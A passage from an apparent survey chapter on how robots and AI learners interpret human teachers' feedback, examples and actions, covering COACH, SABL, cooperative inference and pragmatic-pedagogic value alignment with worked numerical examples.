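The gradient ∇π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the learner taking some actions more often than others. Praise makes the action more likely, an objection makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A version for robots assigns feedback to slightly earlier actions, because people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react.

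One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. They also compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed reward for an action. In one test with TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, then a single reward for doing so again. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot drove off. TAMER can therefore unlearn a behaviour when a teacher gives less praise because the robot has learned it.

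Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally under three types of feedback, including feedback that follows the advantage function. They proved that a modified version converges for all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw images in Minecraft.

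The advantage function only partly describes how people give feedback. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of about zero, yet people gave the alright dog −18.3 for doing so. In the seven-day experiment by Ho and colleagues, people kept rewarding correct steps long after the function would predict almost no feedback. Teachers seem to judge a learner partly by its improvement and partly by a fixed standard, so a model of their responses probably needs to include both.

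COACH also does not need to predict what the teacher will do, since it only reacts to feedback. To predict that feedback, a learner would have to estimate how the teacher thinks the learner usually behaves. Second-order theory of mind is therefore useful even when the teacher only presses a button. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest studying how people model a learner's policy and how their model differs from the actual policy.

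### What teachers think the learner knows

People can judge a learner's skill quite well from its behaviour. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people rated a dog's ability each day as it improved. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their ratings of its improvement since the previous day were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. A learner can therefore expect its teacher to notice how good it is, but shouldn't rely on her noticing every improvement.

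Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people think is going on inside a learner. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, they showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots early, midway and late in training. One cleaned a room without breaking vases, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. The viewers' estimates of progress followed the robots' actual learning curves, but their explanations often overestimated the robots' abilities, describing simple reinforcement learners as planning, remembering and reasoning. In a preliminary study with nine people, viewers thought an agent was trying to reach the exit safely, although its reward didn't include safety.

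By the last videos, remarks that a robot lacked knowledge had almost disappeared. A teacher who sees competent behaviour may therefore assume the learner understands more than it does, and leave out the explanation it needs.

After each video, the same 34 people said how they would help the robot if they could. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analysed their 204 answers. Some people judged the robot by the task ("it fails to even touch the box") and others by its own past ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), which fits the mixture of standards in the dog experiments. Besides praise, correction and demonstration, people proposed giving the robot a map, adding sensors to it or removing some of the vases. A response model that allows only approval and objection can't predict that an owner will move the furniture after the robot breaks a vase.

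Some people would deliberately have done nothing, a few because they wanted the robot to explore by itself, others because they thought it had mastered the task, and one because they had run out of ideas. Silence can therefore reflect nearly opposite judgements of the same behaviour.

The participants could not intervene, so they could only say what they would do. The researchers chose this design because teachers in live sessions adapt to the robot's flaws, which hides how they would naturally teach. But a learner that must predict live reactions will encounter this adapted behaviour, so its designer still needs data from live sessions.

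### Which examples people choose

Teachers also choose examples, and theory gives a standard for judging their choices. Suppose a robot should wash any mug that is dirtier than a certain level, and the teacher has a long row of mugs ordered from spotless to filthy. If she picks mugs at random, the robot's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n examples. If the robot instead asks about the mug in the middle of the range still in doubt, its error halves with each answer. Reaching an error of one in a thousand takes about a thousand examples the first way and about ten the second. A teacher who knows the boundary needs only two examples, the dirtiest mug that can stay and the cleanest that must be washed. *A Computational Teaching Theory* makes this comparison.

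*Mixed Initiative Active Learning* defines a concept's optimal teaching sequence as the shortest sequence of examples that identifies it, and the teaching dimension of a class of concepts as the smallest number of examples that is enough to identify any concept in the class. For the mugs, the teaching dimension is two.

People don't naturally teach this way. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked people to teach a robot a threshold of this kind and found three distinct strategies. None of the teachers started at the boundary. One strategy resembled curriculum learning, which moves from easy examples to harder ones. Khan and colleagues show that this strategy makes sense if the teacher tries to reduce the learner's expected error as much as possible with each example, rather than to use the fewest examples.

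A learner that expects an optimal teacher would badly misread these people. If the teacher begins with a nearly spotless mug and says it can stay, the learner will place the boundary just beyond that mug and wash almost everything. The next section covers how a learner should interpret examples that someone chose to help it. Teachers can also change. Cakmak and Lopes found in 2012 that people gave more useful demonstrations after seeing what useful ones looked like. A response model fitted to untrained teachers may therefore be wrong for trained ones.

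### Fixed, fitted and learned response models

A fixed noisy-rational model needs no data about the teacher. The designer specifies the options the teacher is choosing between, what each is worth under each goal, and a value for β. With well-chosen options, the model can explain some of these findings. For example, Jeon and colleagues treat praise as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected. The model then predicts that people will praise a mediocre action from a bad robot but not from a good one.

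β describes only how random a teacher's choices are. Teachers who reward every step onto the path, or who reward a robot for what they want it to do next, are consistent rather than random. Lowering β to allow for these teachers makes the learner give less weight to all feedback, including feedback it interpreted correctly. Designers can also build particular biases into the model, which a later section covers.

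A fitted model keeps a structure that the designer chose but estimates some of its parameters from the individual teacher. SABL, which Loftin and colleagues published in 2015, assumes that a teacher has a tendency to stay silent after right actions, μ₊, and another after wrong ones, μ₋. She also misjudges an action with probability ε. The probability of silence is then

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε) · μ₊ + ε · μ₋

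P(silence | wrong) = (1 − ε) · μ₋ + ε · μ₊

If an owner praises only 20% of the actions she thinks are right but objects to 80% of those she thinks are wrong, then μ₊ is 0.8 and μ₋ is 0.2. With ε at 0.1, her silence raises the robot's belief that an action was right from 0.5 to 0.74. If she instead praises 80% of the actions she thinks are right and objects to 20% of those she thinks are wrong, the same silence lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.26.

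A variant called I-SABL infers these tendencies while it learns the task. Once explicit feedback has identified some of the right actions with fair confidence, I-SABL can estimate how often silence followed them and use this to interpret silence elsewhere. It needs enough explicit feedback from each teacher to get started, because with almost none it can't easily tell a satisfied teacher from an inattentive one.

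It also needs her habits to stay the same. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that SABL assumes feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current policy. A teacher would violate this assumption if she praised freely at first and then fell silent because the robot had learned. If the robot had learned early on to treat her silence as disapproval, it would then count that silence as evidence against the behaviour it had just mastered. Fitting her tendencies separately for each stage of training would help, but would leave less data for each estimate.

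The third option is to learn the response model from data, with few assumptions about why people respond as they do. Ho and Griffiths describe how this worked for predicting people's choices between pairs of gambles. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists generally beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. Ho and Griffiths caution that such models can perform poorly even in a related domain, and that their predictions are often hard to interpret.

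Data about teaching is harder to collect than data about gambles, which stay the same whoever chooses them. A teacher's feedback depends on what the learner has just done and how skilled she thinks it is. A model trained on reactions to clumsy robots may therefore fail when the robot becomes competent, and every change to the learner may require new data. Simulated users, discussed in a later section, are easier to collect data from, but they can only reproduce habits that were designed into them or learned from their training data.

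The gamble research also suggests a compromise. A model that combined several classic theories predicted choices as accurately as the unconstrained network, with far less data. A model of teachers' responses could combine a few strategies seen in experiments, such as rewarding correct steps, permitted places or improvement, and estimate from each teacher's feedback how much she uses each one. It would still fail with a teacher whose strategy it left out.

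## Learning from a teacher who chooses examples to help

An owner can teach a robot which toys belong in a box by showing it a few of them. A literal teacher picks at random among the toys that belong there, as if no one were learning. A pedagogic teacher picks toys partly for what they convey, so the robot can also learn something from the toys she leaves out. A pragmatic learner interprets the examples on the assumption that the teacher chose them to inform it. To do so, it needs a response model that predicts which examples she would choose for each rule she might have in mind.

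### Two equations that depend on each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who prefers examples that would lead the learner to believe the right hypothesis:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

Here h is the hypothesis the teacher wants to teach and d is the example or set of examples she shows. This is the noisy rationality model again, with the logarithm of the learner's belief as the reward and α in place of β. At α = 0 she picks at random among the examples that fit h.

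The learner then applies Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice as its response model:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) · P(h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that the learner considers. The teacher's choice and the learner's inference depend on each other. Later papers call this system cooperative inference, usually with α fixed at 1. One way to solve it is to start with a literal teacher, work out what a learner would infer from her examples, work out how a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

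Suppose rule 1 accepts only red toys, rule 2 accepts red or blue ones, and the robot considers the rules equally likely. The owner then shows the robot a red toy. A literal teacher would always show a red toy under rule 1 but only half the time under rule 2, so a literal learner gives rule 1 a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3.

Suppose the teacher knows that the learner reasons this way. If she has rule 2 in mind, a red toy would lead the learner to give rule 2 a probability of only 1/3, while a blue toy would make the learner certain of it. She chooses between the toys in proportion to these probabilities, so she shows red with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 1/4. A learner that expects this and sees a red toy gives rule 1 a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 4/5. Each further round of this reasoning makes the teacher less likely to show red under rule 2.

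| Round | Chance of red if she means rule 2 | Belief in rule 1 after seeing red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

After n rounds the belief is 2n / (2n + 1), which approaches 1 but doesn't reach 0.99 until round 50. With α at 2, it reaches 0.99 in round 3 because the teacher avoids ambiguous examples more strongly. Few people would reason through 50 rounds, but Shafto and colleagues point out that people could make the same choices without doing so.

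The equations can have more than one solution. Suppose both rules accept both colours, and the owner has only one red toy and one blue toy to show. The equations hold if she and the robot both expect red to mean rule 1 nine times out of ten and blue to mean rule 2 nine times out of ten. They also hold with the colours swapped. Shafto and colleagues settle on one solution by starting from a teacher who chooses examples at random, which in this case leaves the robot giving each rule a probability of 1/2. An owner and a robot that started from different solutions would misunderstand each other, as the partners in the cooking game did.

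### How people choose and interpret examples

Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments. In the first, 73 students taught or guessed the position of a rectangle on a board. Teachers marked points as inside or outside the rectangle. When they chose two points, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, after adjusting for area. By the same measure, 97% of the outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle. The model predicts both preferences, because such points rule out the most alternatives.

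Other students saw points and drew the rectangle they thought was meant. If they believed a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle, they drew rectangles with those points near the corners. A comparison group, who picked points themselves and then learned whether each was inside, did not tend to do this.

Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, describe this study as showing that learners did better with helpful points only if they knew someone had chosen the points to help them. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the comparison group saw points they had chosen themselves, and Shafto and colleagues analysed where the points lay in the guessed rectangles rather than how accurate the guesses were.

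Their second experiment is a better test because it separately varied how the examples were chosen and what learners were told about the choice. Twenty-eight people each chose three lines out of 27 to teach someone how long the lines in a category tend to be. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long one. Another 84 people saw three lines and judged whether other lines belonged to the category. Those who were told that a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths than those who were told that the lines were random.

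People who saw random lines but believed a teacher had chosen them gave the narrowest range. Three random lines tend to lie closer together than three that a teacher picks to show the extremes, so anyone who mistakes the random lines for the extremes will reject lines that belong.

The third experiment, with 86 students, was about cause and effect. Teachers switched on two of three variables, or the same one twice, to show how the variables affected one another. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97. Learners then saw evidence that fitted two explanations. For example, if someone switches on A twice and B and C come on both times, A may cause both, or A may cause B, which causes C. A teacher who wanted to show the second explanation could have switched on B to show that C follows without A. Since she didn't, the first explanation is more likely. Learners who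 believed that a teacher had chosen the evidence favoured the first explanation.

In the causal experiment, people who had first acted as teachers showed all four effects that the model predicts, while people without that experience showed only two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the former teachers remembered which examples they would use, so they didn't have to work out what a teacher would choose. A machine can do that calculation without such practice, so the more important finding for its designer is that the teachers chose examples roughly as the model predicts.

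That finding seems to conflict with the experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which nobody started teaching a threshold at the boundary. Part of the explanation may be what teachers think learners can perceive. Shafto and colleagues discuss a study by Avrahami and others in which people taught categories whose neighbouring members were hard to tell apart. These teachers preferred examples well away from the boundary. The model also predicts this preference if it assumes that the learner might mistake an item near the boundary for one on the other side. To use the model to predict where the owner will place her examples, a designer therefore has to know what the owner thinks the robot can see.

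Ouyang and Frank studied a harder subject, patterns in text such as "exactly five digits". They asked people on a crowdsourcing site to teach these patterns by writing strings that did or didn't match, and analysed the examples from 39 participants. These participants often wrote a matching string and then edited it slightly so that it no longer matched, as in 12345 followed by 1234. They also mislabelled 6.6% of their strings.

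Ouyang and Frank gave these examples to two programs that had to choose among three candidate patterns. At some settings, a literal learner gave the right pattern a probability of 0.25 and a pragmatic learner gave it 0.8. With α at 1, the value Shafto and colleagues had used throughout, the pragmatic learner had no advantage. Ouyang and Frank suggest that people may choose examples more selectively than α = 1 implies. If so, a designer needs to estimate α for each kind of teaching, and a robot could not count on the gain from 0.25 to 0.8 before a good setting is found.

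### Mutual reasoning as scaling a matrix

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) shows that the back-and-forth between teacher and learner is a standard operation on a matrix. The matrix has a row for each example and a column for each rule, with a 1 where the example fits the rule and a 0 where it doesn't.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 |

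Dividing each column by its sum gives the literal teacher, who under rule 2 shows red and blue half the time each. Dividing each row of the result by its sum gives the literal learner, whose red row is 2/3 and 1/3. Dividing the columns again gives the teacher of round two, and so on. This alternation, known as Sinkhorn scaling, solves the equations when α is 1, all rules have equal priors, and all examples have equal priors.

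Yang and colleagues start with the rows instead, which produces beliefs of 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6 in the same example. Both sequences approach 1. Starting with the rows suits a first teacher who points at a random toy and says whether it belongs. She is equally likely to point at a red toy under either rule, so the learner's first belief is 1/2.

For a matrix with as many examples as rules, the scaling converges if every example can be paired with a different rule that it fits. Communication becomes perfect only if there is exactly one way to do this. In the toy example, blue fits only rule 2, which leaves red for rule 1. If blue also fitted rule 1, there would be two ways to pair them, and the learner would be right only half the time. Yang and colleagues measure success by the average probability that the learner infers the rule the teacher meant. In the toy example, this probability is 2/3 in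 the first round and approaches 1 in later rounds.

In *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) prove that the scaling converges for any number of examples and rules, as long as every example fits at least one rule and every rule has at least one example. They also note that convergence is slower when the matrix contains entries that belong to no complete pairing. Red under rule 2 is such an entry, so the toy example takes 50 rounds to reach 0.99.

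Unequal priors change the outcome. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, extend the result to any priors by treating communication as optimal transport. This is the problem of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort, with a distribution of belief in place of the earth. The same scaling solves it, except that rows and columns must add up to the priors.

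Suppose the robot initially gives rule 1 a probability of only 0.1, and the owner knows this. After seeing a red toy, a literal learner raises that probability to 0.18. With unlimited mutual reasoning, it rises only to 0.2. The robot expects rule 2 so strongly that it still thinks rule 2 is more likely after seeing a red toy, so an owner who means rule 2 has little reason to avoid red. With α at 1, unlimited mutual reasoning doubles any prior below 0.5. The perfect communication in the original example therefore depended on equal priors.

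A mismatch can do more damage. If the owner wrongly thinks the robot considers the rules equally likely, and follows her reasoning through to the end, she will show a red toy only when she means rule 1. She will consider one red toy conclusive, while the robot still thinks she probably means rule 2.

Wang and colleagues prove that such failures develop gradually. As the difference between the teacher's and learner's priors shrinks, so does the difference between their plans, and the same holds for differences in which examples they think fit which rules. In the toy example, a prior of 0.49 leads to a belief of 0.98 rather than 1. When every entry in the matrix is positive, the plans also change smoothly, so a learner that discovers a mismatch can adjust its plan without starting again. According to the paper, models that stop after one or two rounds are more sensitive to a wrong estimate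 of the other party. This is a problem for machines that work with people, who probably stop early.

A designer still can't tell from this how large a mismatch is tolerable, or how to find out what prior an owner attributes to her robot. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the theory to examples that arrive one at a time, with teacher and learner rescaling the matrix before each. Teaching over many steps is harder because both must know the learner's initial prior and keep track of how its beliefs have changed. A later section covers teachers whose picture of the learner is out of date.

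### A teacher who can only answer

In many systems the machine chooses what to ask, and the person can only respond. Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, study people who use their answers to steer such a system. The learner faces a multi-armed bandit problem, in which it repeatedly tries one of several options to find out which are most rewarding. For instance, a search system might show a user words one at a time and ask whether each is relevant to their search.

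A literal user answers each question based only on the option being asked about, while a user who plans ahead also considers what the system will ask next. Peltola and colleagues give an example with ten options arranged in a row and two peaks of reward, one higher than the other. The system first asks about an option whose chance of reward is 0.06. A literal user would almost certainly say no, but a planning user says yes because this makes the system more likely to look near the higher peak next.

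They formalise her problem as a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the decision-maker can see the state. The state is the history of questions and answers, her actions are her possible answers, and the learner's own algorithm determines what follows. The learner then uses noisy rationality to interpret her:

P(answer y | history, goal) = exp(β · Q(history, y; goal)) / Σ exp(β · Q(history, y′; goal))

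Q is the total value, under the user's goal, of the options the learner will try if she gives answer y. The user in this model plans her answers for a learner that takes them literally. The actual learner reasons about that user, and the nesting stops there. Peltola and colleagues describe the result as a simplified interactive POMDP with no physical world beyond the conversation.

If the first of two unrelated options is better, a user who plans her answers will say yes whenever the system tries it and no whenever it tries the other. A system that expects this can identify the better option from a single answer, while a learner that takes her answers literally has to try each option several times.

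Peltola and colleagues ran 100 simulated searches in which a system could ask 30 questions to find a target among 100 words. A learner that took answers at face value found rewarding words faster when the simulated user planned one question ahead than when she answered literally. With the same planning user, a learner that expected planning did better still. But when the user answered literally, the learner that expected planning did markedly worse than the one that took her answers at face value.

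To guard against this, they gave the learner a mixture of both models:

P(answer) = (1 − w) · P_literal(answer) + w · P_planning(answer)

The learner starts without favoring any value of the weight w and estimates it along with the goal. With either kind of user, it performed about as well in the simulations as a learner that had the right model from the start.

Ten students and researchers then tried to lead a system to target words in a set of 20, with 15 questions per word. They accumulated more reward with the mixture than with the literal learner, and the difference was significant at the 0.01 level after 12 questions. Their instructions were to help the system find the word quickly, and they could earn an extra cinema ticket by doing so. This probably encouraged them to steer, so the result doesn't show that people steer when they only want to answer a question.

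Computation limits how far ahead the imagined user can plan. With 100 options, planning four questions ahead would involve 100 million sequences of questions after each initial answer. Peltola and colleagues avoided this by blending all the options the system might try next into a single average one, which leaves eight sequences. Simulated users who planned three or four steps ahead did noticeably better than those who planned one, but the researchers don't expect people to predict a system that far ahead.

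### Learning by gradient descent

Sinkhorn scaling needs a list of hypotheses, but a neural network has unlimited possible parameter settings. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to models trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error fastest.

In each round, teacher and learner see the same small batch of examples, usually 20. The learner reports its current output for each one. The teacher uses these reports to choose the example that she estimates will bring the learner closest to the target. An ordinary learner takes a step based only on that example. The teacher-aware learner also considers the ones she passed over:

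w_new = w − η · g(chosen) − 2βη² · (g(chosen) − average g)

Here w stands for the parameters, η for the step size, and g for the gradient of the error on an example. The average covers the whole batch and weights each example by how likely the learner thinks the teacher was to choose it. The last term moves the parameters further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from the alternatives. If β is 0, the learner assumes that the teacher chose at random, and the last term disappears.

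Yuan and colleagues prove that a teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a step as an ordinary one if β is large enough. The chosen example must also be the one the learner would have expected, and must point the learner closer to the target than the runner-up would. The guarantee is limited because a very large β makes the learner almost certain which example the teacher will choose. The average then nearly equals the chosen gradient, and the extra step shrinks to almost nothing. A second result extends the guarantee to the whole course of learning, under further conditions on the data and the error function.

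The experimental gains were larger than the theorem guarantees. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on regression, on the last layer of image classifiers, on simplifying equations and on inferring rewards from demonstrations. An ordinary learner gained only a little from a helpful teacher compared with random examples. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better with the same teacher, even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had not chosen.

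The learner that anticipated its teacher also learned effectively from a hostile one, who always chose the least helpful example, while an ordinary learner barely improved. The researchers had reversed the sign of β, so that the learner treated her choice as an indication of what not to expect. Because they set β themselves, the learner didn't have to detect the hostility.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the method with human teachers. Each participant saw a map of 25 tiles, some good and some bad, and the learner's current beliefs about them. In every round, the participant chose the most helpful of ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one tile. The teacher-aware learner came closer to the true rewards than the ordinary one on every map, though it learned less from people than from the machine teacher it had been designed for. When a program chose the arrows at random, modelling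 the teacher did not help, which they attribute to over-interpretation.

People in this experiment could see what the learner believed, and in the other tests the learner reported its outputs every round. Shafto and colleagues' theory also assumes the teacher can work out what the learner will infer. A household robot would need a way to show its owner what it has understood before it could rely on her to choose helpful examples.

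### When teacher and learner don't share the theory's assumptions

Cooperative inference assumes that the teacher and learner consider the same hypotheses. Suppose the owner wants red or green toys in the box, but the robot doesn't have that rule on its list. She shows it a red toy. A literal learner becomes two-thirds sure that the rule is "only red". A pragmatic learner becomes nearly certain, because it reasons that she would have shown a blue toy if she had meant the only other rule on its list, even though she never had that other rule in mind.

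Ouyang and Frank found that even people don't reliably consider the same hypotheses. When they showed the teachers' strings to other people, some guessed that the five digits had to be in increasing order, and others took a rule about repeating the letter "a" to apply to any letter. The teachers could have ruled out each guess with one more example, but only if they had anticipated it. A learner can allow for this by reserving some probability for rules that neither it nor the teacher has listed, although it then has to decide what examples such rules would produce.

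Assuming that the teacher is trying to help leads to errors when she isn't thinking about the learner. If the owner is a literal teacher and the two rules are equally likely, a third of the red toys she shows will come from rule 2. A robot that is nearly certain of rule 1 will be wrong about all of these. The next section returns to this error in tasks where a person may just be doing the job.

A robot that is unsure what kind of teacher it has can average over the possibilities, as Peltola and colleagues do with their mixture. If it thinks its owner is equally likely to be literal or fully pedagogic, it expects red under rule 2 a quarter of the time, and after seeing a red toy it assigns rule 1 a probability of 4/5. Shafto and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the learner infers α from the teacher's examples. The learner would need some other evidence about the true rule, because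 one red toy fits both a careful teacher of rule 1 and a careless teacher of rule 2.

A helpful teacher may also know less than the learner supposes. Shafto and colleagues cite their earlier work with Bonawitz, in which preschool children explored a toy less after a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated it, but not after someone unfamiliar with it did the same. The children apparently assumed that a knowledgeable teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. If a robot makes the same assumption about an owner who hasn't considered some question, it will stop looking for the answer even though she never gave one.

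Finally, teachers make mistakes, and how a designer represents those mistakes affects the result. Suppose an owner who means rule 1 shows a blue toy by accident 6.6% of the time, the rate at which Ouyang and Frank's teachers mislabelled strings. If the designer enters this rate in the matrix before scaling it, the scaling treats the accident as an example that the teacher might choose on purpose. With equal priors, the scaled matrix has the teacher showing blue for rule 1 about 21% of the time, and a red toy then raises the robot's belief in rule 1 to only 0.79. If the designer instead scales the original matrix and then adds a 6.6% chance of the wrong colour under each rule, the belief rises to 0.93.

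## Interpreting what the teacher does in a shared task

The teachers in the previous section only taught, but a person cooking with a robot is also trying to make a meal. Each of her actions helps make the meal and also gives the robot evidence about which meal she wants. She has a reason to inform the robot only to the extent that a better-informed robot will help her more. This situation is an assistance game, in which the human and the robot share a reward that only the human knows. However, the standard solution to the game requires them to agree on their policies beforehand.

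### Solving for both players together

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces that agreement with a model of how people choose. The model starts from the noisily rational teacher of Shafto and colleagues, who wants the learner to believe the right hypothesis, but its teacher wants the pair to finish their shared task.

In each turn the robot acts first, and the human sees its action before choosing hers. Let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect if the state is s, the robot's belief is b, they take actions a_H and a_R, and her goal is θ. The human then chooses by noisy rationality:

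P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Q includes everything the robot will do after seeing her action, so an action that makes the robot more useful is worth more to her. This makes her pedagogic. The robot uses the same formula as its response model when it updates its belief, which makes it pragmatic:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) · b(θ)

It picks the action with the highest expected Q, averaged over her possible goals and her likely replies. The value of a pair of actions is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows:

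Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a′_H, a′_R; θ)]

These equations are circular. Q depends on the belief b′ that the robot will form, b′ depends on how likely she was to act that way under each goal, and that likelihood depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last turn, where Q is just the immediate reward because nothing follows. For each earlier turn, they look for choices by her and interpretations by the robot that are consistent with each other, given the turns they have already solved.

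The solution was tested in a simulated kitchen where a human and a robot prepare a meal together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, and the human can't say which meal she wants. In one example she wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. She takes the same actions with two kinds of robot, and in the second turn she waits. A literal robot, which assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, fails to infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it makes soup.

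With four recipes and a robot that initially considers them equally likely, the pair succeeded this often:

| How reliably the human chooses | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human's choices are too random for the robot to learn much from them. The large gains at higher values of β come from changing the human as well as the robot, and the simulated human follows exactly the model that the robot assumes. So the rise from 46% to 97% is what a pair could gain if people behaved as the model predicts.

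The model also requires the human to know what the robot believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can infer this from its behaviour, and they treat her errors as noise. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, studied what people do when they can see the belief directly. Twenty-five people online and ten in person guided a robot arm to one of three objects. People gave less input in the half of the trials where a display showed the probability the robot assigned to each object.

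Hoegerman and colleagues changed the response model to match. In the new model, the penalty for an input is the change in distance to the goal plus the size of the input multiplied by the robot's displayed belief in that goal. Suppose the display shows 80% for the fork and 20% for the spoon, and the user can either let go or push one unit towards what she wants. The penalty for pushing is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 if she wants the fork and −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 if she wants the spoon. With β at 2, she lets go 40% of the time if she wants the fork and 17% if she wants the spoon, so letting go raises the robot's belief in the fork to 0.91. The old model adds the full size of the input whatever the robot believes. Pushing and letting go then have the same penalty under both goals, so letting go doesn't change the robot's belief. In a second in-person study, a robot with the display and the new model did better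 than one with no display and one with the display and the old model.

### Two conventions that both work

The equations of Fisac and colleagues, like those of cooperative inference, can have several solutions. In their example, a human presses a red or a blue button to make the robot fetch a red or a blue object. Each button can stand for its own colour or for the other one, and either convention works if the human and the robot both expect it. Both conventions are equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by changing alone.

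A robot that expects the colours to be swapped will fetch the wrong object for almost everyone. People tend to settle on the convention that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. The equations don't represent what stands out to a person, and Fisac and colleagues leave this problem open.

Two players could also learn a convention by playing repeatedly. For the repeated game introduced earlier, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's shortfall has two main parts, the shortfall of the joint plan the human follows and the loss while the assistant catches up with each change of plan. Their human algorithm therefore changes its policy rarely, and their assistant algorithm adapts quickly. If the two also share a code beforehand, so that the human can use a sequence of actions to name the policy the assistant should adopt, the shortfall after T rounds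 grows roughly with √T instead of T^(3/4). Leaving out constants, that is 100 instead of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. However, the assistant sees the reward after every round, which a household robot usually wouldn't.

### What a literal learner can't infer

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac choose among conventions by starting from a human who ignores the robot and using what she would do alone as the focal point. They then add three more levels of reasoning.

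Their example is a building task with two possible shapes. The players have already put one block on top of another. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the next block and the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns one point, and each wrong block loses one. Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to the human wanting the low shape.

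| Player | Reasoning | What the player does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H0, a literal human | Builds as if alone | Low: side. Tall: side or top, equally often |
| R1, a literal robot | Assumes the human is H0 | After side: puts its block on top. After top: puts its block at the side |
| H2, a pedagogic human | Predicts how R1 will respond | Low: side. Tall: top |
| R3, a pragmatic robot | Assumes the human is H2 | After side: builds the low shape. After top: builds the tall shape |

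R1's mistake follows from Bayes' rule. H0 always places a side block if she wants the low shape, and does so half the time if she wants the tall one. If b is the robot's prior belief in the low shape, a side block raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

A prior of 0.3 rises only to 0.46. The robot should add a second side block only if its belief is above one half, so it puts its block on top and builds the tall shape. If the human puts her own block on top, R1 becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and also builds it. For any prior below one third, nothing she can do in this turn gets her the low shape. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes she makes no mistakes.

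The same limit appears whenever every best action for the true goal is also a best action for a rival goal. If the true goal has k best actions and the rival has m, including those k, then seeing one of the k actions raises the learner's belief in the true goal from b to at most m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

H2 avoids the limit by predicting R1's choices, which the model treats as slightly random. With the robot's rationality parameter, β_R, set to 1, R1 follows a side block with another side block 46% of the time, and follows a top block with a side block 88% of the time. A human who wants the tall shape can expect 1.08 points from a side block and 1.76 from a top block, so she chooses the top. One who wants the low shape can expect 0.92 points from a side block and −0.24 from a top block, so she chooses the side. Because the two goals lead to different actions, R3 can be certain which shape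 she wants after seeing either one.

Without this randomness, R1 would always take its best action and build the tall shape whatever she did, so she would have no reason to prefer one block over the other.

### When one round is enough

In the red and blue toy example, mutual reasoning took 50 rounds to reach a belief of 0.99. That teacher chose examples in proportion to the learner's belief, so she still picked the worse one fairly often. The rational H2 always picks the best action, so even a small preference produces a definite signal.

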